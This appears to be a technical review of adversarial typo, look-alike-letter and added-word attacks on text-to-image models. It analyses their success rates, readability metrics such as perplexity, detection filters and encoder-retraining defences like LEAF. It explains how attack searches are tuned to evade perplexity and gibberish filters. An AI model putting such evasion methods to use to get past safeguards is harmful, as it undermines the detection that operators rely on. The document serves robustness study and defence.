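| A bunch of bananas on a wooden table | A bunch of bandanas on a wooden table | bandanas | invalid: bandanas are correct |
| A photo of a bat | A photo of a bat and a ball | sports equipment | invalid: a missing animal is not a failure |
| A photo of a warthog | A photo of a warthog and a traitor | a warthog and a person | partly valid: a missing warthog is a failure, an extra person is not |

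"A read ball" would break the rule against new English words, but most readers would probably understand it. The comparison has to cover each object separately. With the warthog prompt, for example, the CLIP score against the clean prompt might fall only because the picture now includes a person, so the tester has to check for the warthog itself.

Checking that the meaning stayed the same can change an attack's success rate considerably. Suppose an attack alters 100 prompts and 80 of them produce images that don't match the clean prompt. Readers still expect the original picture for 60 of the 100, and 45 of those 60 produced a wrong image. The other 35 apparent successes came from prompts that no longer clearly asked for the original picture. The model therefore failed on 75% of the valid prompts, while the attack caused a real failure in 45% of all attempts. A study should report both percentages,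 because the first measures how vulnerable the model is to valid prompts and the second measures how often the attack works.

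## Readability against success

An altered prompt can keep its meaning and still look odd. For example, "A rde ball on green grass" describes the same picture as the correctly spelled version, but the typo is obvious. Readability matters to attackers because strange prompts are easy to catch, and to testers because few people type them. The evidence that readable prompts do less damage, as researchers often assume, is weaker than it looks, partly because few studies measure readability.

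### Perplexity

The usual automatic measure is perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a language model. Lower values mean more ordinary text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the standard definition. For a prompt of T tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the language model gives token i after processing the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, as if the model were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step.

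Now suppose one of those tokens has a probability of one in a million. The effect depends heavily on the length of the prompt.

| Length of prompt | Every token at 1/50 | One token at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 50 | 595 |
| 20 tokens | 50 | 82 |
| 75 tokens | 50 | 57 |

The same bad token multiplies the perplexity of the shortest prompt by twelve but hardly changes that of the longest, which is about as long as CLIP allows. A prompt can therefore have a low perplexity and still contain an abnormal word.

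Real typos are more complicated than this example because a misspelled word usually breaks into several tokens, and only the first may be surprising. After "de" and "vel", the model may give "oment" a fairly high probability, which brings the average back down. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, so values from different language models aren't comparable. The measure requires a model that predicts text from left to right. Hugging Face notes that it is not well defined for models such as BERT, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

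The September 2024 manuscript of the survey by Zhang and colleagues omits the logarithm from the formula and describes higher values as more natural. Both are mistakes, and the first doesn't make the second correct, since likelier tokens give a lower value even without the logarithm. The printed formula can only give values from 0.37 to 1. For the four-token prompt, the bad token would raise the value from 0.980 to 0.985 instead of from 50 to 595. Published perplexities run into the hundreds and thousands, so researchers are evidently using the correct formula.

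### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers often describe a good attack as imperceptible, by which they may mean that it makes few edits, produces ordinary language, or passes an automatic check. Zhang and colleagues list a measure for each property under the same heading: edit distance, perplexity, and the share of altered prompts that a given checker fails to flag.

A prompt can have one of these properties and lack the others. The automatic check in the table is a spell checker. The last two columns are judgements, not test results.

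| Altered prompt | Edit distance | Ordinary language to a reader? | Passes a spell checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A black bic)cle … | 1 | no | no |
| Big Ben in the rain (Cyrillic B in "Ben") | 1 | yes | probably not |
| A combination lock secures the entrance to a secret chamber fowl neuroscience | 18 | no | yes |
| A photo of a silver salmon and a feather | 14 | yes | yes |
| A red bell on green grass | 1 | yes | yes |

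The first example comes from *CAHS-Attack*. Its edit distance is one, the smallest possible, yet a reader would notice the bracket immediately. The bracket is also an unlikely typing error, unlike "bicylce", which has an edit distance of two. So edit distance is a poor guide even to which typos look natural.

A person can't tell the Cyrillic letter from a Latin one, but a program that looks for words mixing two alphabets would find it at once. The prompt ending in "fowl neuroscience" passes the spell checker because both are real words, although they make no sense there.

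"A red bell" has all three properties but isn't a valid attack on "a red ball", because it means something different. Any search that combines character edits with a fluency requirement risks producing such prompts. Most edits to "ball" produce a misspelling, which the requirement penalises, while "bell" and "bull" are real words. The search therefore tends towards edits that change the meaning and needs a separate check to exclude them.

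Zhang and colleagues partly merge the last two properties when they argue that a grammar checker could detect ungrammatical prompts. It probably could, but many ordinary image prompts are ungrammatical too. Whether a prompt stands out depends on what people normally type into an image generator, which is often a list of keywords.

### Two penalties in the search

Du and colleagues tried to make readability part of their attack. While their search looks for words that spoil the picture, it also tries to keep this penalty low:

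λ · F + γ · (1 − S)

F is high when the prompt isn't fluent. S is the prompt's similarity to the clean one, measured with BERTScore, which matches the words of the two prompts. The weights λ and γ control how much each part counts. The paper's list of settings gives no value for either, so a reader can't tell how heavily the search weighted fluency.

The fluency term is

F = −Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · log pᵢⱼ

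Here wᵢⱼ is the search's current weight for word j at position i, and pᵢⱼ is a language model's probability for that word given the preceding words. When nearly all the weight at each position is on one word, F approximately equals the number of positions times the logarithm of the perplexity, so lowering F lowers the perplexity.

A word with a probability of 1 in 50 adds 3.9 to F, while one with a probability of 1 in a million adds 13.8. The search should pick the rarer word only if the extra damage to the picture exceeds λ times the difference in F.

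Du and colleagues tested the penalties' effects by running the attack on long prompts with each penalty switched on or off. As before, text similarity is measured between the prompts' CLIP vectors, and a lower FID means more realistic images.

| Penalties | Success rate | Text similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 0.37 | 39.1 |
| Fluency only | 81.7% | 0.79 | 29.4 |
| Similarity only | 89.8% | 0.51 | 39.9 |
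| Both | 81.2% | 0.84 | 29.7 |

The fluency penalty causes almost all the loss of success, lowering the success rate by 9.6 percentage points when used alone. The similarity penalty lowers it by 1.5 points alone and by 0.5 when added to the fluency penalty. If each row covers all 1,000 object classes, chance could explain both smaller differences.

The table doesn't measure readability, so it doesn't show that readable text lowers an attacker's success by about ten points. Text similarity measures how close two prompts are in meaning, as CLIP represents it, so a jumble of the right keywords could score higher than a fluent sentence about something else. The results show what happened when the researchers switched on a fluency penalty, but not whether the prompts became more fluent.

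The fluency penalty raised the similarity even more than the similarity penalty did. Du and colleagues attribute this to the fluency penalty taking the preceding words into account, while BERTScore compares words individually and can miss a change in their order. The fluency penalty may also have led the search to change fewer words. GPT-4 wrote the long prompts, so their original words are probably easy for a language model to predict, and a fluency penalty would favour keeping them. If so, some of the ten-point drop comes from the smaller edits. The number of changed words would help to settle this, but the table doesn't include it.

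The 91.3% success rate without penalties is probably also too high. The text similarity of 0.37 is far below the 0.69 that remained after random changes to the short prompts. Apart from the object's name, which the search protects, many of these prompts probably have little in common with the originals. Some of the successful ones would presumably fail a check that the meaning had stayed the same, and excluding them would shrink the drop in success rate caused by the penalties.

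However, the success rate may understate the effect of the penalties. One failure among 100 candidates seems to be enough to count as a success. If every class had the same failure rate, a success rate of 91.3% would mean that 2.4% of candidates fail, and 81.2% would mean that 1.7% do. The penalties would then have cut the failure rate per candidate by almost a third.

The printed examples suggest that the penalties, which include a fluency term, didn't reliably produce fluent text. One long prompt begins "A mean like hourglass consists of two renfrepanels". Another describes a yurt with "a balance or praying covering". A description of clogs became "A type of camouflage with a long, rigid beak", which is grammatical but absurd. These few examples can't show how common such text is.

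A direct test would measure the perplexity of the finished prompts with a different language model, because the search optimised them against the first one and may have found text to which only that model assigns a high probability. Human ratings, such as those Yu and Rieser collected for altered questions about pictures, would be better still.

### Catching odd prompts automatically

A simple filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. It should catch short strings of nonsense, but it can miss a few bad tokens in a long prompt, as the 75-token example shows.

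One remedy is to measure perplexity in small windows. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tests this on chatbot prompts. It splits each prompt into windows of equal length and uses the highest perplexity among them. In the 20-token example, a five-token window containing the bad token has a perplexity of about 362, compared with 82 for the whole prompt.

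Harmless rare words, such as an unusual surname or the name of a little-known species, also affect the filter more when the window is smaller. With a window of one token, the filter's decision depends only on the prompt's rarest token.

Prompts from ordinary users can have high perplexity, for example when they are noisy or in several languages. To make their test hard, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with about the same range of perplexities as the more fluent attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity then separated the two groups no better than chance. That result follows from the test's design, so it doesn't mean that perplexity fails against gibberish.

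Their own detector tracks how uncertain a language model is about the next token, and raises an alarm when the uncertainty stays above its usual level. On one model, Llama 2 7B, it reached an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed filter. The usual level comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Stable Diffusion has no such instructions, so an image version would need another baseline, such as a collection of ordinary image prompts. Image prompts are also short, so there is little text in which a lasting change could appear.

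For image generators, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Exploitable*, report average perplexities of 569 and 653 for two sets of fluent adversarial prompts, compared with 505 for human-written prompts and 4,736 for an older method. They also ran a gibberish detector on the same groups:

| Prompts | Average perplexity | Flagged as gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 505 | 51% |
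| Fluent attack, first version | 569 | 26% |
| Fluent attack, second version | 653 | 33% |
| Older method | 4,736 | 100% |

The detector flagged about half of the prompts that people had written, and a smaller share of the fluent adversarial ones. This result reflects the detector more than the attack. Its developer, madhurjindal, recommends it in *autonlp Gibberish Detector 492513457* for tasks such as checking chatbot input, and reports 97.36% accuracy. The detector sorts text into four classes: noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean. A copy of its description on Hugging Face defines clean text as words that form a complete and meaningful sentence, such as "I love this website".

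Many image prompts don't meet that definition. For example, "Tiger, watercolor, soft light" is a normal image prompt but not a complete sentence. According to Zhang and colleagues, the human-written prompts in the table came from users of Lexica, an image generation website. The detector's high accuracy on its own validation data may not carry over to such prompts. The flagged share also depends on whether "mild gibberish" counts as gibberish, which the detector's description leaves to the user.

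A filter that wrongly flags 51% of non-adversarial prompts would be useless in practice. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts are adversarial gibberish and the filter catches all 10, it also flags about 505 of the other 990, so only about 2% of the flagged prompts are adversarial.

The lower rates for the fluent prompts suggest that they are tidier than what people type, so they don't show that the prompts resemble human ones either. Complete, polished sentences might stand out in a collection of real prompts. To show that its prompts look normal, a study should compare them with prompts people actually write and count both unusually high and unusually low scores as differences.

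The average perplexities need similar care, because a few extreme prompts can dominate an average. If nine ordinary prompts each have a perplexity of 50 and a tenth has 5,000, the average is 545. The human average of 505 could come from a group like this or from keyword lists that all score around 500. A median would help distinguish the two.

Comparing each altered prompt with its clean version also helps, because the final value alone doesn't show how much the prompt has changed. A keyword list that goes from 800 to 900 has barely changed, while a plain sentence that goes from 30 to 900 has become very strange.

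### When readability really costs success

Requiring prompts to be readable can't improve a perfect search, because it only removes options. Real searches are far from perfect, so if success falls when a study adds the requirement, the reason may be that few damaging prompts are readable or that the search is bad at finding them.

Du and colleagues' results on long prompts include examples of both a possible trade-off and one search simply working better than another. They measured text similarity rather than readability, but the same reasoning applies.

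| Method | Success rate | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| ATM, 50 steps | 68.7% | 0.97 |
| ATM, 100 steps | 81.2% | 0.84 |
| ATM, 150 steps | 67.2% | 0.82 |

The 50-step search did better than random changes on both success and similarity, and the 100-step search did better than the 150-step one on both. Only going from 50 to 100 steps appears to involve a trade-off, with success rising by 12.5 points and similarity falling by 0.13. A better search might reduce that loss of similarity.

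SAGE, which looks for ordinary sentences that an image generator gets wrong, gives clearer evidence that the search method matters. Requiring prompts that human raters accepted as valid lowered the success rate by 12.5 points when GPT-2 proposed the words, but by only 2.3 points when LLaMA did. The overall success rate was nearly the same with both models, so most of the drop with GPT-2 came from using a weaker language model.

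The gibberish PEZ produces when it recovers prompts from images also comes largely from its method. Its objective measures only how closely the prompt's CLIP vector matches the image's, so it doesn't reward readable text. Kim and colleagues' method, which favours probable text, scored nearly as well as PEZ with prompts of the same length.

An attacker has to trade readability for success when the limit on edits leaves no readable option. Suppose the attacker may change one letter of "astronaut" and must keep the meaning. Nearly every edit produces a visible misspelling, and the main exceptions are look-alike letters from another script. A better search wouldn't help, because no correctly spelled alternative exists. A limit of five added characters is almost as strict, since it leaves room for one short word but not for "and a feather".

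Misspellings work by breaking a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, which fluent text can't do. Fluent prompts have to cause errors by other means, such as naming two objects that could both fill the same outline. If a typo attack succeeds more often than a fluent one, the model may just be weaker against typos, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that making a prompt readable lowers its success rate.

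An attack can give up readability and still fail. Adding five random characters to the end of a prompt barely changed the images, and Shahgir and colleagues' search couldn't replace one object with another using only keyboard characters.

To measure the trade-off, a tester could run the same search several times with different weights on the fluency penalty, keeping the edit budget and the number of tries fixed. For each weight, the tester would record how often new images fail, the prompts' perplexity under a separate language model, and the share of prompts that readers still understand as intended. This gives a curve instead of the two points from switching the penalty on and off.

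The tester should then repeat the experiment with a stronger search. If success recovers at the same level of readability, the first search was too weak. If success drops at the same level of readability across several different searches with generous budgets, the trade-off is probably real for that model and edit budget.

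## Which part of the model fails, and whether retraining repairs it

Researchers disagree about which part of the model an adversarial prompt exploits. Zhuang and colleagues trace Stable Diffusion's weakness to its CLIP text encoder, and *CAHS-Attack* reached the same conclusion two years later. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* argues that misspelled prompts also cause errors in the diffusion process, which generates the image.

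An altered prompt can harm the picture only by changing the encoder's vectors. If the encoder gave "a rde ball" the same vectors as "a red ball", the same seed would produce the same picture. A perfect encoder would therefore fix every typo that a reader can understand. The dispute is over whether typos change the vectors a lot or the generator is too sensitive to small changes.

Extra words, by contrast, should change the encoder's output. If adding a peafowl to a prompt for a mountain makes the mountain disappear from the image, the generator is more likely to be at fault.

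### What a successful attack can show

Zhuang et al. and *CAHS-Attack* both attack only the text encoder and find that the images get worse. This shows that disturbing the encoder can be enough to degrade an image. But neither study changed one part of the model while keeping the other fixed, so they don't show how much of the damage a more robust generator would have prevented.

Some results in *CAHS-Attack* count against a simple version of its diagnosis. On long prompts, four older attacks lowered the similarity between the clean and altered text vectors from 1 to about 0.8, but the images matched the clean prompts about as well as before.

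Struppek and colleagues have more direct evidence for look-alike letters. They subtracted CLIP's vector for a Latin character from its vector for a Korean or Arabic one, then added the difference to the vectors of an English prompt. The pictures shifted towards the corresponding culture, although no letter in the prompt had changed. The cultural association therefore comes from the encoder, and the generator renders it.

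When two objects compete, the best evidence points to the generator rather than the text encoder. In the mountain-and-peafowl test by Du and colleagues, the encoder processed the two objects separately and so could not have confused them, which means the mountain must have been lost during denoising. The test covers only one pair of objects, but it isolates the generator better than a search for damaging typos can.

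### Two slopes

Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two parts by running their typo search with two new objectives. The first attacks only the encoder, by choosing the altered prompt whose text vector is furthest from the original's. (The printed formula has the wrong sign and would reward similarity.) The second is meant to attack only the diffusion process, and maximises

α · cos(altered text, clean text) − β · cos(images, clean text)

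where the second cosine is the average over the generated images, and α and β are weights. The search therefore looks for a typo that keeps the text vector close to the original but spoils the picture.

The researchers altered between 0% and 80% of the words in each prompt. At each level, they averaged the text similarity and the CLIP score of the images, then fitted a line relating the CLIP score to text similarity. For typos in ChatGPT's prompts, the slope was 0.21 for the attack on the encoder and 0.46 for the attack on the diffusion process, so the same fall in text similarity came with more than twice the fall in CLIP score under the second attack. The team's ordinary search objectives gave slopes between these two, which they take as proof that their attack misleads both parts.

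The paper describes this result inconsistently. One sentence says that attacking the encoder gives the *steepest* slope, and another gives the largest gap between the two attacks as 0.15, although 0.46 − 0.21 is 0.25. The individual slopes fit the paper's conclusion, so those two sentences are probably wrong.

A bigger problem is that the two objectives would produce different slopes even if the encoder caused all the damage. Suppose the clean prompt has an image score of 28 and a text similarity of 100, and the search has found two typos:

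| Typo | Text similarity | Image score | Fall in image score per point of text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 23 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| B | 60 | 24 | 4/40 = 0.10 |

The attack on the encoder selects B because B has the lower text similarity. The attack on the diffusion process selects A, which has a higher text similarity and a lower image score. The diffusion attack has the steeper slope because its objective favors that combination.

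The slopes show that text similarity doesn't fully predict the damage, since two prompts equally far from the original can spoil the picture to different degrees. But the similarity score compares one summary vector per prompt, while Stable Diffusion's denoising network uses 77 token vectors. A typo could ruin the vector for "ball" while barely changing the summary vector, and this encoder error would then look like a fault in the generator.

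### Retraining against five letters

Retraining gives a better test. If the encoder is at fault, repairing it should restore the pictures without any change to the generator.

Struppek and colleagues did this for five look-alikes of the letter "o". They started with two copies of the CLIP encoder, froze one as a teacher, and trained the other to do two things:

- give an ordinary prompt nearly the same vectors as the teacher does
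- give a prompt with a foreign "o" nearly the same vectors as the teacher gives the Latin version

The first goal matters because the generator was trained on the old encoder's vectors. If a new encoder represented ordinary prompts differently, the generator would need retraining too.

Training took 500 steps, each with 128 ordinary prompts and another 128 for each foreign letter. With the new encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, nearly all the cultural bias disappeared, though small effects remained in some cases, such as for the African letter. The FID was 17.05 before training and 17.22 after, so overall image quality hardly changed.

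This is strong evidence that the encoder causes the look-alike effect. The training is a much narrower defence, because the test used the same five letters and an attacker can choose from thousands of others. A filter that replaces look-alikes with Latin letters would be simpler, but it could damage names of people and places that a user deliberately writes in another script.

### How LEAF trains an encoder to ignore typos

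Typos are harder to train against because there are so many of them. The 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues found no defence against misspelled prompts. Spelling correctors helped against the random errors in *ProTIP*, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite their own earlier work showing that attacks on text classifiers can easily get past these correctors.

Their own defence, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), retrains the encoder on the most damaging typos it can find. Its objective is

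min_θ Σᵢ max_{S′ᵢ} ‖f₀(Sᵢ) − f_θ(S′ᵢ)‖²

Here Sᵢ is a clean caption, S′ᵢ is a version within the allowed edit distance, f₀ is the original encoder and f_θ is the encoder being trained. The inner part finds the typo that moves f_θ's vector furthest from f₀'s vector for the clean caption. The outer part then adjusts f_θ to move that vector closer to the original.

The search for typos has to be fast, because training repeats it for every caption. LEAF does it in two steps:

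1. Pick 50 random positions in the caption, put a space in each one in turn, and keep the position where the space does the most damage.
2. Try 50 random characters in that position and keep the most damaging one.

LEAF's search takes 100 trials per caption, whatever its length, so the computer can process many captions together. For a batch of 128 captions, it took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, the more thorough search used for the team's attacks. In a test on a smaller CLIP model, training with either search produced almost equally robust encoders.

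LEAF also rejects edits that create new English words. Without this ban, training would teach the encoder that "beer" means "bear". CLIP's accuracy at classifying photographs was 74.7% before text training, 72.6% after training with the ban and 65.5% after training without it. Without the ban, stronger training attacks also moved the text vectors for different objects closer together, so the encoder was losing distinctions it needed.

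### What LEAF repairs

The researchers first tested the encoder on AG-News, a collection of news stories in four categories. CLIP classified each story by comparing its text with a picture that stood for each category, while an attacker changed one character. LEAF raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 63.3% with a hardened image encoder, and from 44.7% to 60.1% with the ordinary one. Accuracy on unaltered stories fell by less than one percentage point in both tests.

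Training on random edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, about half the 18.7-point gain from the full method, which searches for the worst typo.

For image generation, Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the new encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and replaced both encoders in SDXL, leaving the generators unchanged. They searched for new typos against each encoder, so the retrained versions were tested on the typos found to be most harmful to them. The table gives average CLIP scores, multiplied by 100, for COCO captions. "Recovered" is the improvement from retraining as a share of the original model's drop from its clean score.

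| Characters edited | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | Recovered | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | – | 31.90 | 31.80 | – |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 11% | 28.33 | 29.37 | 29% |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 27% | 24.65 | 27.14 | 34% |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 26% | 21.45 | 24.69 | 31% |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 20% | 19.07 | 22.45 | 26% |

LEAF helps at every edit budget here, but it recovers at most about a third of the lost score, and only a ninth for a single edit in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In that model, the retrained encoder also loses 0.50 points on clean prompts, slightly more than the 0.43 it gains against the worst one-character typo. Someone who rarely makes such damaging typos might reasonably keep the original encoder. The trade-off is much better in SDXL, which loses only 0.10 points on clean prompts.

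Results were similar on a second set of captions, from Flickr30k, except that with one edit, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher with its original encoder (30.72) than with LEAF (30.37). With 5,000 captions, even this small difference is probably not due to chance. With two edits, LEAF again scored higher, at 28.43 to 27.71.

### Why the pictures recover less than the text

LEAF repairs the text vectors far better than the images. After one edit to a COCO caption, the similarity between the clean and altered text vectors was 0.56 with Stable Diffusion 1.5's original encoder and 0.87 with LEAF. LEAF raised the image score by only 0.43 points.

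Retraining also works better in tasks that don't involve generating images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested image search with the same size of CLIP model that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. The original model ranked the right photograph first for 49.1% of clean captions and 37.3% of captions with one damaging edit. LEAF, again with a hardened image encoder, raised the result for edited captions to 45.1%. That recovers about two-thirds of the loss, compared with a ninth for image generation. However, the search attack had a different goal, which was to make each caption resemble an unrelated text.

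This gap could mean that the generator is too sensitive to small errors that remain in the text vectors, as Gao and colleagues would expect. It would fit the figures just as well if LEAF repaired each caption's summary vector but left much of the damage in the other token vectors. Image search compares only the summary vectors, which are what LEAF's objective repairs. The generator uses all 77 token vectors, and the objective doesn't directly require the others to return to their original values.

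Researchers could test this by retraining the encoder on all 77 vectors. If the pictures then recovered almost completely, the encoder would be the cause of most typo damage. If they stayed poor even with all the vectors close to their original values, the generator would be the more likely cause. A typo can shift later words to different positions, so the training would need to match each word with its counterpart in the original prompt.

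No encoder can repair all of the damage, because a misspelling such as "scop sign" no longer shows which word the user meant. Two or more edits to a short word will often have this effect, so full recovery isn't realistic.

### Training the generator instead

Martirosyan and Karmanov (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation*, argue that a robustness test of the generator should leave out the text encoder, so they alter the vectors after the encoder has produced them. One method replaces some of the token vectors with zeros, and the other multiplies their entries by random numbers.

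In one demonstration, applying the second method to 10% of the tokens in a long prompt ruined an image from Stable Diffusion 3. But the random numbers had a standard deviation of 100, so many entries became dozens of times larger. No typo is known to change entries that much, so the result is weak evidence of how the generator handles ordinary errors.

The researchers also applied both methods during training. They used DreamBooth, a standard procedure, to teach Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL to draw particular objects, such as one person's backpack, from a few photographs. DreamBooth ties each object to a code word, in this case "sks". They trained one version of each model normally, one with zeroed vectors and one with random multiplication. They then gave all three versions misspelled prompts from GPT-4o, such as "a poto of sks bakcpack", and measured how far each image was from a training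 photograph.

The paper reports that the altered training gave better results in 65.0% of cases for Stable Diffusion 3 and 66.0% for SDXL. These figures are about what chance would produce. In the backpack results for Stable Diffusion 3, zeroing beat normal training on 24 of 49 prompts and multiplication beat it on 16. At least one of the two beat it on 31 prompts, which gives the published figure of 63.3%. If all three versions were equally good, normal training would come first a third of the time, so at least one of the other two would beat it in about 67% of cases.

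Martirosyan and Karmanov therefore don't show that training the generator this way helps against typos. Altering the vectors directly, as they do, is still useful because it can show how the generator responds without the encoder's influence. A better version would use the changes that real typos make to the vectors.

### Typos in Stable Diffusion 3

The same data provide limited evidence of how Stable Diffusion 3, which uses T5 alongside CLIP, handles typos. In one example, the untuned model produced a dog for "An image of dog in black" but a person for "An image of dg in blak".

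One pair of images is weak evidence, but the DreamBooth results include dozens of prompts per object. Some prompts misspell the object's name, and others misspell only words such as "photo". The table compares the two groups for four objects, using the normally trained version. The numbers are average distances from the training photograph, so lower is better.

| Object | Name spelled correctly | Name misspelled | Prompts in each group |
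|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.0216 | 0.0217 | 16 and 33 |
| Sneaker | 0.0233 | 0.0339 | 12 and 36 |
| Dog, first set of photographs | 0.0192 | 0.0322 | 29 and 20 |
| Dog, second set of photographs | 0.0245 | 0.0297 | 27 and 20 |

Misspelling "backpack" made no difference on average, but misspelling "sneaker" moved the images much further from the photograph. The images of dogs also got worse, although some of the changes to "dog" were severe. Removing one letter takes away a third of the word, and a few prompts contain another English word instead, such as "do" or "fog". The code word "sks" may also have helped the model generate the right object when it couldn't recognise the name.

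These results suggest that adding T5 doesn't make a model immune to typos, assuming the researchers ran Stable Diffusion 3 with all its encoders. Finding out whether T5 helps would require the same test with T5 switched off. The results are compatible with the tiny average effect that ready-made alterations had on FLUX-1.1-Pro, since an average over many kinds of alteration can hide a large effect from misspelled nouns.

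### When a prompt works on another model

Testing whether a prompt transfers between models can also help locate the fault. If a prompt causes errors in two models that share an encoder but have different generators, the encoder is a plausible common cause. If it causes errors in two models with unrelated encoders, the cause is more likely something both models have learned about language or images.

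Du and colleagues report that the prompts ATM found for Stable Diffusion also affected DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. This shows that such prompts can transfer between models, but not how often they do. DALL-E 2 also uses CLIP text vectors, so that result is compatible with a fault in the encoder. The Midjourney result is harder to interpret without knowing how that system processes text.

Gao and colleagues ran their search on DALL-E 2 itself, so their case study of that model doesn't measure transfer. To measure it, they would have had to take the typos that worked on Stable Diffusion and try them unchanged on DALL-E 2.

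Some services use a language model to rewrite prompts before generating an image, which can hide the generator's weaknesses. If the language model turns "a rde ball" into "a glossy red ball on a lawn", the typo never reaches the encoder. A good image may then only show that the rewriting step corrects spelling, and the generator may be just as fragile as before. A tester should save the rewritten prompt where the service reveals it, and test the generator separately if possible.

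### Misspelled instructions and misspelled text

A typo can also be part of what the user wants. The model should draw a black dog when someone types "blakc dog", but it should copy the misspelling when someone asks for a sign that reads "BLAKC DOG".

*Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) tests the second ability as part of a 1,140-prompt benchmark of six models, including DALL-E 3, Gemini 3.1 Flash, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL. In one example, DALL-E 3 wrote the requested text correctly, including its deliberate typo, but gave the person in the picture an extra arm.

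The benchmark scores written text by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words requested. If a sign should read "Pink Bear Ahead" and the model writes those words correctly but adds four more, the error rate is 4/3, or 1.33. On the prompts that test every skill at once, most models had rates above 1, which the researchers attribute to overly long or additional text. Across all six models, the error rate rose by 243% from the easy prompts to the hard ones.

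These figures measure how well the models write, not whether they understand misspelled instructions. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque also made versions of their tests with typos and synonyms, which are closer to adversarial prompts. But if a model does worse on a prompt that has both, the score alone can't show which one caused the problem.

Making a text encoder robust to typos may conflict with rendering deliberate misspellings. LEAF trains the encoder to give a misspelled caption nearly the same vector as the correct one, which could remove the information the generator needs to reproduce a deliberate mistake. A spelling corrector would have the same problem unless it left quoted text alone. Tests of a defence against typos should therefore include a few prompts that ask for misspelled signs, and count a corrected sign as a failure.
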